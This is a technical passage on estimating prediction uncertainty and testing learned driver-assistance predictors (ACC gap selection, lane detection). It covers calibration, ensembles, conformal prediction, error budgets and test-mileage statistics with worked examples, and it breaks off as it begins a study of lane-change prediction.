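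The BlueCruise investigations suggest two further links. The ACC and the emergency brake both relied on cameras and radar, so the same conditions can defeat both. Driver attention can also decline as the automation improves. The NTSB refers to decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automated systems and tend to become complacent. A predictor that errs half as often may therefore cut the hazard rate by less than half if drivers respond by watching the road less. The budget can account for these links only if engineers estimate the chance of an error during demanding events and the chance of then catching that error, instead of using averages over all driving.

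ISO 26262's numerical targets for random hardware failures, expressed as rates per hour of operation, are not suitable as accuracy targets for the model. Engineers can estimate how often electronic parts will fail largely without knowing which road the car is on. A predictor's errors, however, depend on the road, the weather and the driver, and the same input can produce the same error in every car that runs the model.

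The units also differ. A model that predicts the gap setting every 30 seconds, the interval in the first BMW study, makes 120 predictions an hour. If developers treat a target of one failure in 100 million hours as a limit on wrong predictions, the model can make only one mistake in 12 billion predictions. No model of driver preference will come near that, and none needs to, because most of its mistakes occur when nothing demanding is happening or only make the gap longer. Developers can instead calculate an acceptable rate of unsafe errors per demanding event by dividing an acceptable hazard rate by the rate of demanding events and the chance that nothing catches the error. With the numbers above, reducing the hazard rate tenfold would require the predictor to make an unsafe error in at most one out of a hundred demanding events.

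## Estimating how reliable a single prediction is

An error budget uses averages, but an ACC has to act on one prediction at a time. Knowing that a gap predictor is right three times in four does not tell us whether its current prediction is wrong. The ACC therefore needs a confidence estimate with each prediction, in a form it can use to choose between settings.

Suppose a car offers time gaps of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2 s, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.62, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. The most likely setting is 1.0 s, but there is a 38% chance that the driver wants a longer gap. If the developer accepts at most a 5% chance of choosing too short a gap, the function should apply 1.8 s, which leaves a 4% chance that the driver wants 2.2 s. With a limit of 1%, it should apply 2.2 s.

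This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Many classifiers output numbers that add up to one but do not match how often the answers are right. A standard support vector machine, the classifier in the BMW studies, outputs only a class and a distance from the boundary between classes, so a developer would first have to convert that distance into a probability.

### Calibration and what it can hide

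A model is well calibrated if, among all the predictions to which it gives a confidence p, a share p is correct. Nobody can check this for a single prediction, which is simply right or wrong. Engineers therefore sort test predictions into bins by confidence and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share that was correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the size of the bins:

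ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Here is an example with 1,000 predictions.

| Mean confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 558 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.037, so the model's confidence is off by 3.7 percentage points on average. The model is too confident in every bin.

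A model can have a low ECE and still be dangerously overconfident in one context. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, all with 90% confidence, and 100 of them are in snow at night. It gets 8,960 of the 9,900 ordinary cases right, but only 40 of the 100 in snow. In total 9,000 are correct, which is exactly 90%, so the ECE is zero even though the model's accuracy in snow at night is only 40%. Engineers can find this only if they compute the error separately for snow at night, which requires enough recordings of those conditions.

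A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. If drivers choose 1.0 s in 40% of all cases, a model that always gives 1.0 s a probability of 40% is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about context. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), a paper on aircraft landing, therefore also checks sharpness, which is how narrow the stated uncertainty is. A developer wants the sharpest model that is still calibrated.

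### Noise in the situation, ignorance in the model

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is noise (aleatoric uncertainty), which more recordings of the same signals won't remove. For example, a nervous passenger may affect the driver's choice but not the car's signals. The second is a gap in the training data (epistemic uncertainty). If the data contain no snow, adding recordings of snow would help make predictions in snow more reliable.

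Perception research makes the same distinction. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives a camera image taken at night as an example of noise and an object missing from the training data as one of ignorance. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018) reports an experiment with a laser-based vehicle detector. The noise estimate depended on the detected vehicle's distance and how much of it was hidden, and the ignorance estimate was associated with how accurate the detections were.

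Unpredictable driver behavior and inconclusive training data can produce the same final probabilities. For example, if two gap predictors trained on the same data each give 1.0 s and 2.2 s a probability of 50%, their agreement indicates that the driver is unpredictable here. If one instead gives 1.0 s a probability of 100% and the other gives 2.2 s a probability of 100%, their average is still 50% each, but the disagreement shows that the data did not settle the question. A single set of probabilities can't distinguish these cases, so several of the methods below run more than one model.

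### The main estimators

**Temperature scaling** corrects the confidence of a model that already exists. A neural network classifier computes a raw score z for each setting and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number τ first:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The developer picks the τ that best fits a set of held-out cases. With raw scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for the four gaps, the probability of the first gap is 0.83 without scaling and 0.58 with τ = 2. Scaling keeps the gaps in the same order, so it doesn't change accuracy, and it adds only one division per score. But the same τ applies to every context. If the model is well calibrated on dry roads and far too confident in snow, no single τ can make it well calibrated in both.

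More flexible calibrators learn a curve that maps stated probability to observed probability. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) compares three of them on the predicted probability that a vehicle is about to change lanes. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, beta calibration fits a smooth curve, and Venn–ABERS returns a range of probabilities whose width indicates how well the data support the correction. Calibration reduced accuracy by between 0.4% and 0.6% with one of the two underlying models. With the other, it improved accuracy in most cases and reduced the calibration error. A lane change is a context that an ACC could use, so this result is closer to context prediction than most work on perception. A learned curve still applies the same correction to any two predictions with the same stated probability,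 even if they were made in different weather.

**Deep ensembles** train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, or with different designs, and run all of them on each input. The average is the prediction, and the spread between members measures ignorance. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, used three networks that estimate the distance to the lead vehicle from a pair of camera images. Each network outputs a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i², and the variance of the ensemble is

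σ² = average of σ_i² + variance of the μ_i

The first term measures noise and the second measures disagreement between the networks. If the networks estimate 30, 31 and 35 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, the noise term is 1 m² and the disagreement term is 4.7 m². The combined standard deviation is then 2.4 m.

An ensemble multiplies the computing and memory required, since the car has to store and run every copy of the network. Intel Deutschland's *Safewahr Abschlussbericht*, a German project report, objects to ensembles for this reason. But the burden depends on the size of the networks. Li and colleagues removed unneeded connections from their three networks, which then took up 33 MB and produced an estimate in about 14 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. A gap predictor with 30 input signals would be far smaller.

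A more serious weakness is that all members of an ensemble can make the same mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) tested a ten-member ensemble that predicts how a bumper beam deforms. The ensemble was more accurate than a single network with dropout, but its uncertainty band contained the true value at only 42.2% of time steps because the members shared a bias. The dropout model's band always contained the true value. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since there were only five test simulations and none involved driving, but shared bias could well occur in driving predictors too. For example, ten gap predictors trained without sleet data may all treat sleet as light rain.

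**Dropout** imitates an ensemble with one network. Many networks are trained with randomly chosen units switched off, so that they don't rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off after training, runs the same input many times and measures how much the outputs vary. This uses less memory than an ensemble but doesn't save running time. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which concerns medical images, found little benefit beyond 20 to 30 runs. It also found that the estimate depends on where the dropout layers are, and that dropout tends to mark large regions as somewhat uncertain without locating the errors.

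Dropout is one approximation to a Bayesian neural network, in which every weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Exact calculation is rarely possible, so developers approximate it by drawing many sets of weights, which takes even more computation. In the 2018 laser-detector experiment, estimating the network's ignorance was judged infeasible in a moving car, while estimating noise took only a single run. Faster chips and smaller networks have since made estimating ignorance more feasible.

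**Gaussian processes** predict by comparing an input with the training examples, using a similarity function that the developer chooses. The prediction is a weighted combination of the known answers, in which similar examples count most. Its variance grows as the input moves away from all the training examples, so no extra models are needed to show when relevant training data is lacking. The exact method compares every training example with every other. For the largest recording in the first BMW study, with 28,773 samples, the table of comparisons would have 828 million entries and take 6.6 GB. Computation time grows with the cube of the number of samples. The method also depends on the similarity function, which is hard to choose when thousands of signals describe each moment of driving.

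A simpler Bayesian model shows the same useful behaviour with little computation. Dahl (2023), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction Models and Threat Detection for Lane-Keeping Assistance*, fitted a curve to noisy points between 0 and 8 and then extended it past 8. The fit quickly became poor, and the model's predicted standard deviation grew as it did.

**Detectors of unfamiliar inputs** measure how far an input lies from the training data, not whether the prediction is right. They may use the input's distance to the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation, or how badly a second network reconstructs the input after compressing it. The developer sets a threshold on the resulting score. Detectors are useful because a classifier's confidence can be meaningless outside its training data. Intel Deutschland notes that, for an object absent from the training data, the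 network's output probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%.

A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary inputs produces more than one false alarm an hour when the system makes a prediction every 30 seconds. The detector also misses familiar situations in which the driver is unpredictable, and it flags harmless new ones, such as playing a radio station for the first time.

Ensembles and dropout can also serve as detectors, because members tend to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested both methods on networks that drive a simulated car, using unfamiliar conditions and deliberately damaged networks. Both gave warnings several seconds before many failures, and even small ensembles detected most failures without false alarms. These results are much better than the one for the bumper beam.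 The contrast suggests that disagreement is a good warning when something has visibly changed, but a poor measure of error when every member has learned the same bias.

### Conformal prediction

None of these estimators guarantees how often it will be right. Conformal prediction adds that guarantee to any of them, but its output is a set of possible answers instead of one. It requires a calibration set of cases with known answers that the developer did not use for training.

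For the four gap settings, suppose there are 999 calibration cases, each with the car's signals and the gap the driver chose. The developer runs the trained model on every case and gives it a score

s = 1 − p(the setting the driver chose)

which is near 0 if the model expected the driver's choice and near 1 if the choice surprised it. The developer then sorts the scores and picks a threshold q. For n cases and an error level α, q is the score at position

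k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 cases and α = 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so q is the 990th smallest score. If q is 0.93, each later prediction set contains every setting with a score of at most 0.93, which means a probability of at least 0.07. The function applies the longest gap in the set.

| Probabilities for 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2 s | Prediction set | Gap applied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01, 0.00 | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
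| 0.62, 0.25, 0.09, 0.04 | 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 s | 1.8 s |
| 0.30, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 | all four | 2.2 s |

If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 calibration cases, the set contains the driver's choice with a probability of at least 99%. When all 1,000 scores are sorted together, the new case's score is equally likely to take any place, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. This holds regardless of how good the model is or what shape the distribution has.

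Whenever the set contains the driver's choice, the longest gap in it is at least as long as that choice, so the car gives the driver a shorter gap than they wanted in at most 1% of cases. A poor model needs large sets to meet this limit. A model that was always as uncertain as in the last row of the table would keep the car at 2.2 s all the time, which is safe but no better than a fixed setting.

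The guarantee covers what the driver wants, so a tailgater's 1.0 s still counts as a correct answer.

Li and colleagues applied the method to the distance itself. They trained their three networks on 29,580 pairs of images from a driving simulator, all showing the same model of lead car at noon in clear weather, and used 10,000 further cases for calibration. Their score was the error in the distance divided by the ensemble's standard deviation, so the interval widens when the networks disagree. At a target of 80%, the intervals covered the true distance well in conditions like the training data. An ACC also needs the relative speed, which depends on two successive images. Either estimate can miss, so the guarantee for distance and speed together drops to 60%.

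The intervals became wider in simulated heavy rain and at night. This is encouraging, but the widening comes from the ensemble. The guarantee does not apply in these conditions because clear noon images are not a fair sample of what the camera sees then.

### Why the guarantee is only an average

The 99% is an average over all cases, so the errors can be concentrated in one condition. If snow at night makes up 1% of driving, the set could miss the driver's choice every time it snows at night and still satisfy the guarantee, as long as it never missed elsewhere. Calibrating separately for snow at night solves this, but the developer needs at least 99 such cases for an error level of 1%. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the threshold is infinite and the set includes every setting. The car then uses the longest gap until the developer has collected enough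 cases.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. A manufacturer draws one calibration set and installs the resulting threshold in every car, so an unlucky draw affects the whole fleet. With 999 calibration cases and a 1% target, the true error rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points across draws.

Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, show how much this can matter. They used conformal prediction to bound how hard the lead vehicle might brake, and limited the ACC's acceleration accordingly. Their target was that a calibration set should give at least an 80% chance of staying safe over the next ten time steps, and that at least 85% of calibration sets should achieve this. In 10,000 simulated trials, each with its own calibration set, the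 ordinary threshold met the 80% criterion in only 52.23%. A stricter threshold met it in 99.97%. To get the stricter one, Lee and colleagues raised the level 1 − α by

√( ln(1/β) / (2n) )

where β is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. This raised the assumed braking of the lead vehicle from 1.56 to 2.10 m/s² on average, still far below the worst case of 8 m/s².

The correction has to be smaller than α, or the level exceeds 100%. For a 1% error level and β = 5%, making it that small takes about 15,000 cases, so the 999 in the example are far too few for this version of the guarantee. Tighter formulas would need fewer cases.

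The simulation is also easier than real driving. Each time step lasts 0.01 s, so the ten steps cover 0.1 s. The lead vehicle's acceleration in each step is independent of the one before, whereas a real driver who brakes hard keeps braking. Lee and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover such dependence over time, or a change in how lead vehicles behave.

### Consecutive samples and changing conditions

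Dependence over time is a problem for any conformal method that uses driving data. The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Samples from one drive are not exchangeable. At one sample every 30 seconds, 999 samples cover just over eight hours of driving. If the driver changed the gap six times in that period, the recording holds seven choices, each repeated about 140 times, and the 990th smallest score is a poor guide to the next drive. Taking one sample from each of 999 separate drives comes much closer to exchangeability, at least for a driver whose habits are stable.

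Time-series variants apply the guarantee to a whole stretch of driving instead of a single prediction. The simplest variant divides the error level among the steps. To keep the chance of any miss in ten successive predictions below 1%, each prediction gets an error level of 0.1%, and with 999 cases the threshold becomes the largest score. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls this solution naive and uses a tighter one, which gives each trajectory a single score with tuned weights. Both restore the guarantee for the whole stretch, provided that the recorded stretches are exchangeable with the new one.

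When conditions change, a developer can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. If 10% of a new market's driving is in snow but only 1% of the calibration cases are, each snow case should count about ten times as much, and each of the others slightly less. This restores the original guarantee if the weights are right and driver behaviour within each condition has stayed the same. Reweighting cannot help with a condition that is missing from the calibration set.

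Another variant adjusts the error level during driving:

α_next = α_now + γ(0.01 − m)

where m is 1 if the last set missed the driver's choice and 0 if it did not. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers a level of 1% to about 0.5%, so the sets grow, and it takes 99 correct sets to undo the change. Over a long period the share of misses returns to about 1% whatever happens to the data, but there is no promise for any particular moment. The car must also learn when it was wrong. A driver who presses the gap button provides that information, but one who leaves the button alone may be content or may not have noticed.

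### From lane points to offset and heading

A lane detector can output a standard deviation along with the position of each lane point. *Semi-Local 3D Lane Detection and Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) checked such estimates by grouping points with similar predicted uncertainty and comparing that uncertainty with their actual sideways error. The two differed by 11% on average. The predicted uncertainty was larger, as it should be, in sharp curves, at long distances and where something hid the line.

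Lane keeping acts on the offset c₀ and slope c₁ of the fitted line, so the uncertainty has to pass through the fit. In a weighted fit, each point counts in proportion to 1/σ². If X is the matrix whose rows are (1, x) for each point, and W the diagonal matrix of the weights, the covariance of the two coefficients is

(XᵀWX)⁻¹

For four points on a straight lane at 10, 20, 30 and 40 m, with standard deviations of 5, 10, 15 and 20 cm, the formula gives a standard deviation of 8.6 cm for the offset and 0.0051 radians (0.29°) for the heading. At 30 m/s, that heading uncertainty corresponds to a sideways drift of 15 cm per second.

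Conformal prediction can turn this into an interval with a guarantee. The score is the error in the heading divided by its stated standard deviation. To measure the error, the developer needs an accurate reference, such as a surveyed map. If the 990th smallest of 999 scores is 3.5, the interval is the estimated heading plus or minus 3.5 stated standard deviations, or about 1°. In the earlier example, an error of that size took the car to the lane line in 1.5 s. Neither end of the interval is the safe one to assume, so the function can use the interval only to judge whether the lane estimate is good enough to steer by.

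The covariance formula assumes that the points' errors are independent, so ten times as many points would reduce the stated heading uncertainty to about a third, even if they all lay on the same tar seam. The detector can also assign high confidence to points on a sharp seam, so neither its output nor the fit would indicate a problem.

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, carried point uncertainty through to the fitted boundaries in openpilot to limit the effect of deliberate disturbances to the image, which also move many points together. *Camera Agnostic Two-Head Network for Ego-Lane Inference* (2024) addresses the simpler question of which lane the car is in, and rejects answers whose uncertainty exceeds a chosen limit. Precision fell sharply when the limit was above 0.9, mainly because the network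 then accepted answers at places such as intersections, where the lane cannot be determined from any image.

### Uncertainty in a lane-keeping decision

Dahl's doctoral work, sponsored by Volvo Cars and its software affiliates, went on to use uncertainty in a driving decision made by a function that detects unintended lane departures and steers the car back. The driver must be able to overpower this function, so it can only steer gently and has to start early. Dahl puts the necessary warning time at 1 to 1.75 s, so the system has to predict the car's path that far ahead.

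Dahl, Rodrigues de Campos and Fredriksson (2023), in *Prediction-Uncertainty-Aware Threat Detection for ADAS*, proposed four rules for combining a predicted departure with the model's uncertainty, so that the car would intervene only on trustworthy predictions. They tested each rule with five learned models, using data from 3,150 hours of driving that Volvo recorded in 2013. The tests included inputs with faults that were absent from the training data, and using the uncertainty made the system markedly more robust to them. One rule worked best for predictions 1 s ahead and another for predictions 2 s ahead.

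A plain neural network performed as well as recurrent and Bayesian networks when Dahl selected its inputs carefully. The most useful inputs were the offset and slope of the lane markings and the angle of the front wheels.

In this design, the car does not steer when confidence is low. That suits a function that steps in occasionally while the driver is steering, because a missed intervention leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without the function. It would not suit hands-free lane centring, where the driver relies on the car to steer all the time. The recordings also covered only professional drivers, mostly young men. The researchers labelled a departure unintended if the car crossed the line by no more than half its width and returned within four seconds, so some of these departures may have been deliberate swerves around an obstacle.

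### Camera experiments from 2025

The network in the 2025 aircraft-landing study predicts the positions of points in a camera image, with a standard deviation for each. These standard deviations were close to the observed errors, but they would have had to be about 20% larger to be fully calibrated on the validation data. The same adjustment would be easy to make for lane points, though the percentage would have to be estimated from road data.

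A wrong camera angle affects all lane points. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025) estimates the sensors' positions and angles during driving, with conformal intervals. For the camera's up-or-down tilt, the 99% intervals were on average 0.66° wide on KITTI and 0.88° wide on DSEC, both public sets of driving recordings.

A tilt interval 0.66° wide allows an error of about a third of a degree either way. With a camera 1.3 m above the road, a lane point 30 m ahead could then appear anywhere from 26 to 35 m away, and a 3.5 m lane could appear 3.1 to 4.0 m wide there. An error in tilt shifts all the points together, so the covariance of the fit doesn't include it, and the developer has to add it separately to the uncertainty in the offset and heading.

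## Testing the predictor: how much data, and from which conditions

An error budget sets the highest rate of unsafe errors a developer can accept from a predictor. The developer then has to show by testing that the predictor stays below this rate, and a lower rate requires more test driving.

### What driving without failure proves

Suppose a car drives for T hours and the predictor makes no unsafe error. If such errors occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none is

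P(no error in T hours) = e^(−λT)

A high rate makes an error-free test unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the test would have had only a 5% chance of ending without an error. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, so with 95% confidence

λ < 3/T, approximately

Verifying a target of 0.0000001 failures per hour, or one in 10 million hours, therefore takes 30 million failure-free hours. A hundred test cars driving day and night would need 34 years. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the test grows to 47 million hours. If the developer then repairs the fault, strictly speaking, the count has to start again, because the earlier hours tested a different program.

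The best-known uses of this rule concern deaths in automated cars. A commentator calculated on the blog Driverless Future that a self-driving car would have to cover 291 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. That is nearly three times the average distance between deaths in human driving. Covering the average distance once without a death proves little, since a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 37% chance of doing so.

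Estimating the fatality rate takes far more driving than bounding it. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the research institute RAND calculated that 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to support the bound, but for 400 years, or 8.8 billion miles in total, to estimate the rate to within 20%. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, which RAND considered too few for any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

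Estimates by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo range from 5 to 30 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises them for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 3/T rule avoids this problem but still requires errors to be independent and occur at a constant rate.

Littlewood and Strigini described this difficulty in 1993, using the example of commercial aviation and a bound of one in a billion. Verifying that bound would take 3 billion failure-free hours if it applied to each hour of flight. Strigini made the same argument about vehicles on public roads in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025.

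A context predictor does not have to meet such a target alone. In the error budget, a hazard rate of one per million hours allowed the gap predictor one unsafe error per 100 demanding events, such as hard stops by the car ahead. The rule also works for events, so 300 demanding events without an unsafe error would support that limit. At one event per 100 hours, this takes 30,000 hours of driving, compared with 3 million to test the complete car. This reduction depends on the budget's other two numbers, which engineers must measure separately.

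### The BMW recordings by the same measure

The first BMW study set aside the last 80 of the roughly 240 hours in its largest recording for testing. If a model had made no errors in those 80 hours, its error rate would have been below 3/80, or roughly 0.04 per hour, with 95% confidence, which would still allow one error every 27 hours. The shortest recording leaves only 16 hours for testing, which raises the bound to 0.19 per hour.

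The models made errors far more often than this, but the data could not have supported a safety claim even if the models had made none.

Counting samples makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 80 hours contain about 9,600 samples, and 3/9,600 is an error rate of only 0.03% per prediction. But consecutive samples are not independent, which was also the problem with calibration samples in conformal prediction. If the correlation between one prediction's error and the next is ρ, and fades steadily over time, n samples are worth only about

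n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.98, the 9,600 samples are worth about 97, and the bound rises to 3%.

Hours of driving can be correlated too. If a predictor fails only in sleet, the number of separate spells of sleet in the test matters more than the number of hours. Splitting a recording by time, as the BMW researchers did, makes the problem worse. With a recording that ran from January to September, they would have trained the model on winter and spring and tested it only on summer.

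A model personalised to one driver has little data by design. Someone who uses ACC for 300 hours a year would need 100,000 years to reach 30 million hours. The driver's habits will change long before then, and each time the car retrains the model, the earlier tests apply to a model that is no longer in use.

Segler and colleagues distinguish between signals that are informative for every car, for a group of drivers, and for only one driver. For example, some drivers in the field study chose their driving mode partly by whether they had a passenger. The researchers warn that data from a manufacturer's test fleet can reveal only the relationships that hold for every car, because test drivers sometimes operate functions unrealistically. A predictor has to learn one driver's habits in that driver's car, after the manufacturer has finished its tests.

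The manufacturer can still test the procedure that trains the models. It could recruit 300 drivers at random, train a model for each, and check every model against the same safety requirements. If all 300 pass, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar drivers would get a model that fails. This result applies to customers only if they resemble the recruited drivers and their models train on about as much data.

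A model shared by all drivers is much easier to test. Micus and colleagues had 716,000 function activations from customer cars. If the activations were independent, an error-free test on a tenth of them would put the error rate below 0.005% per activation.

### Testing each context and weighting the results

A developer who tests on ordinary drives spends most of the time in easy conditions. It is more efficient to divide driving into context classes, test the predictor in each, and combine the results according to how often each class occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the overall probability of failure as

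θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

where θᵢ is the probability of failure in class i and wᵢ is that class's share of real driving. The shares together form the operational profile. Here is an invented example for a lane detector.

| Condition | Share of driving | Bad lane estimates in this condition | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear markings | 80% | 0.5% | 0.40% |
| Night | 15% | 2% | 0.30% |
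| Glare from a low sun | 4% | 8% | 0.32% |
| Missing markings | 1% | 40% | 0.40% |

The overall rate is 1.42%, which doesn't match the rate in any of the four conditions. Roads with missing markings contribute as much to it as all daytime driving on clear roads. A test set with equal numbers of images from each condition would give an average of 12.6%, about nine times the rate that drivers would experience.

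Lane detection researchers already publish results by condition. CULane, a widely used public set of road images from Beijing, sorts its test images into categories that include night, dazzling light and missing lines. Detectors do much worse where the lines are missing than on ordinary roads. These scores measure how well the detected lines match hand-drawn ones, so a developer has to convert them into offset and heading errors before using them in an error budget.

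Testing each class separately makes it practical to collect enough images of rare conditions. In the example, one ordinary image in a hundred shows missing markings, so collecting 300 of them takes about 30,000 images from normal driving. A test team that drives to unmarked roads can record 300 in a day, but it needs to visit many roads because images from the same road are correlated.

The method assumes that the shares are right and that each class is reasonably uniform. If the car is sold in a region where 3% of driving is on roads with missing markings, and correspondingly less is on clear daytime roads, the overall rate rises from 1.42% to 2.21% without any change in the detector. Zhao and colleagues note that the shares also change over time, for example because of new roads and roadworks. Within a class labelled "rain", a failure that occurs only in cloudbursts can go unnoticed. If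 a developer sets a separate 95% bound for each of four classes, the chance that all four hold may be as low as 80%.

Developers also have to choose which conditions to treat as separate classes. *Towards Incorporating Contextual Knowledge into the Prediction of Driving Behavior* (Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues, 2020) studied how traffic density affects predictions of other vehicles' sideways movement. The model's median lateral error was only 0.18 m, yet the study found density highly relevant to improving its performance. This evidence comes from motion prediction, but gaps and lane changes also depend on traffic, so density is an obvious candidate for testing a gap predictor.

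**Importance sampling** applies the same idea within a class. The developer tests dangerous cases more often than they occur and gives their results a smaller weight, equal to the case's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one following event out of 10,000, but in one test out of ten. Each hard-braking test has a weight of 0.001. If 20 out of 1,000 tests end in failure, all with hard braking, the estimated failure probability is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or 0.00002 per event. Ordinary testing would produce one such failure per 50,000 events on average.

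This works only if the developer knows the real frequencies and has guessed correctly where failures occur. Each of the 900 tests with gentle braking has a weight of 1.11, so one failure among them would add 0.0011 to the estimate, 55 times as much as all the hard-braking failures together. If such failures are rare, most sets of tests will contain none, and the estimate will be too low.

### Scenario databases and simulation

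A scenario database stores driving situations so that engineers can repeat them. Engineers describe these scenarios at several levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "the vehicle ahead brakes on a motorway". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as an initial gap of 20 to 70 m and braking of 2 to 9 m/s². A concrete scenario, the only kind that can be run as a test, fixes every value, as in the earlier collision example with a 30 m gap and 8 m/s² braking.

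*Adaptive functional testing for autonomous trucks* (Elgharbawy, Scherhaufer and colleagues, 2019) describes how Daimler combined such scenarios with road tests for functions including ACC. Engineers use data mining to extract scenarios from field recordings and turn them into tests a computer can run. They also replay recordings through new versions of the software to see whether an earlier mistake, such as failing to detect an oncoming vehicle, still occurs. Before production, they test the software in simulation, on test tracks, on public roads with trained supervisors, and finally in drives by the intended users.

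A database can contain only situations that somebody has recorded or imagined. In replayed recordings, the traffic also does not respond to the software under test. If a new gap predictor would have made the car follow 36 m closer, the recording can't show whether another driver would still have cut in.

Simulation solves this by letting the other vehicles react, but it assumes that failures occur as often in the simulator as on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical test of this assumption. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Running 4,000 simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. The simulator passes only after the developer improves it, when it produces 58 near misses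 in 2,000 runs (2.9%).

The developer then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtains a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval applies only to the simulator's rate. The 500 road scenarios alone put the real rate between about 1.8% and 5.0%, and more simulation doesn't narrow that range. Zhao and colleagues also warn that equal rates can hide different failures, and that comparing rates is not very informative when failures are rare. If neither the road test nor the simulator produces a crash, their crash rates will match even if the simulator is poor.

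For a gap predictor, simulation is better for studying what happens after an error than for estimating how often errors occur. Engineers can simulate a 1.0 s gap and a hard stop quite accurately, but they cannot easily simulate which gap a particular person would want on a wet evening, because that preference is what the predictor was trained to predict. For a lane detector, the simulator must produce realistic images, including worn paint and shiny tar seams.

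### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the manufacturer installs the predictor in customer cars but does not connect its output to any function. The car records what the predictor would have done and compares it with what the driver did. If 100,000 cars each use ACC for 300 hours a year, the manufacturer collects 30 million hours of data annually. This method suits a gap predictor well because the driver's own gap setting is the correct answer.

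But the recorded answer only shows what the driver wanted, so shadow running counts a predictor as correct when it matches a tailgater's short gap. If the driver keeps 66 m and the predictor would have chosen 30 m, shadow running records the error but not what would have happened if the car had closed to 30 m. Drivers may also respond differently to a car that changes its own gap, for example by watching the road less.

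Lane detection is harder to check this way because the driver's actions don't show exactly where the lane boundaries are. The car's path is only a rough guide to them, because drivers cut corners and move away from lorries.

The volume of data is another limit. Segler and colleagues cite up to 25 GiB per car per hour, which would come to about 800 million gigabytes over 30 million hours. Cars would have to send back mainly the moments when the predictor and the driver disagreed, so the manufacturer would miss most cases in which both were wrong.

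After shadow running, a manufacturer can first let the predictor act in a few cars. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give a mathematical basis for this common practice. They aim for moderate but useful confidence that accidents are unlikely in early operation, because strong assurance cannot be achieved before a vehicle is in extensive use.

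Releasing the predictor in stages helps because a manufacturer can justify a small increase in use much sooner than a full release. Suppose that every error rate seemed equally plausible before the test. After T hours without an error, the probability of another t hours without one is then T/(T + t). After 30,000 error-free hours, there is a 91% chance of no error in the next 3,000 hours, but only a 50% chance of none in the next 30,000. This calculation fails if the new cars face different conditions from the old ones, as they would if the first stage took place in summer and the next in winter.

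### How much accuracy can fall between two motorways

The best evidence that test results may not carry over comes from lane-change prediction. In his 2023 dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, De Candido used two public sets of motorway recordings, highD from Germany and NGSIM from the United States. He trained ten types of neural network to predict from three seconds of driving whether a vehicle would stay in its lane or move left or right, and roughly how soon.

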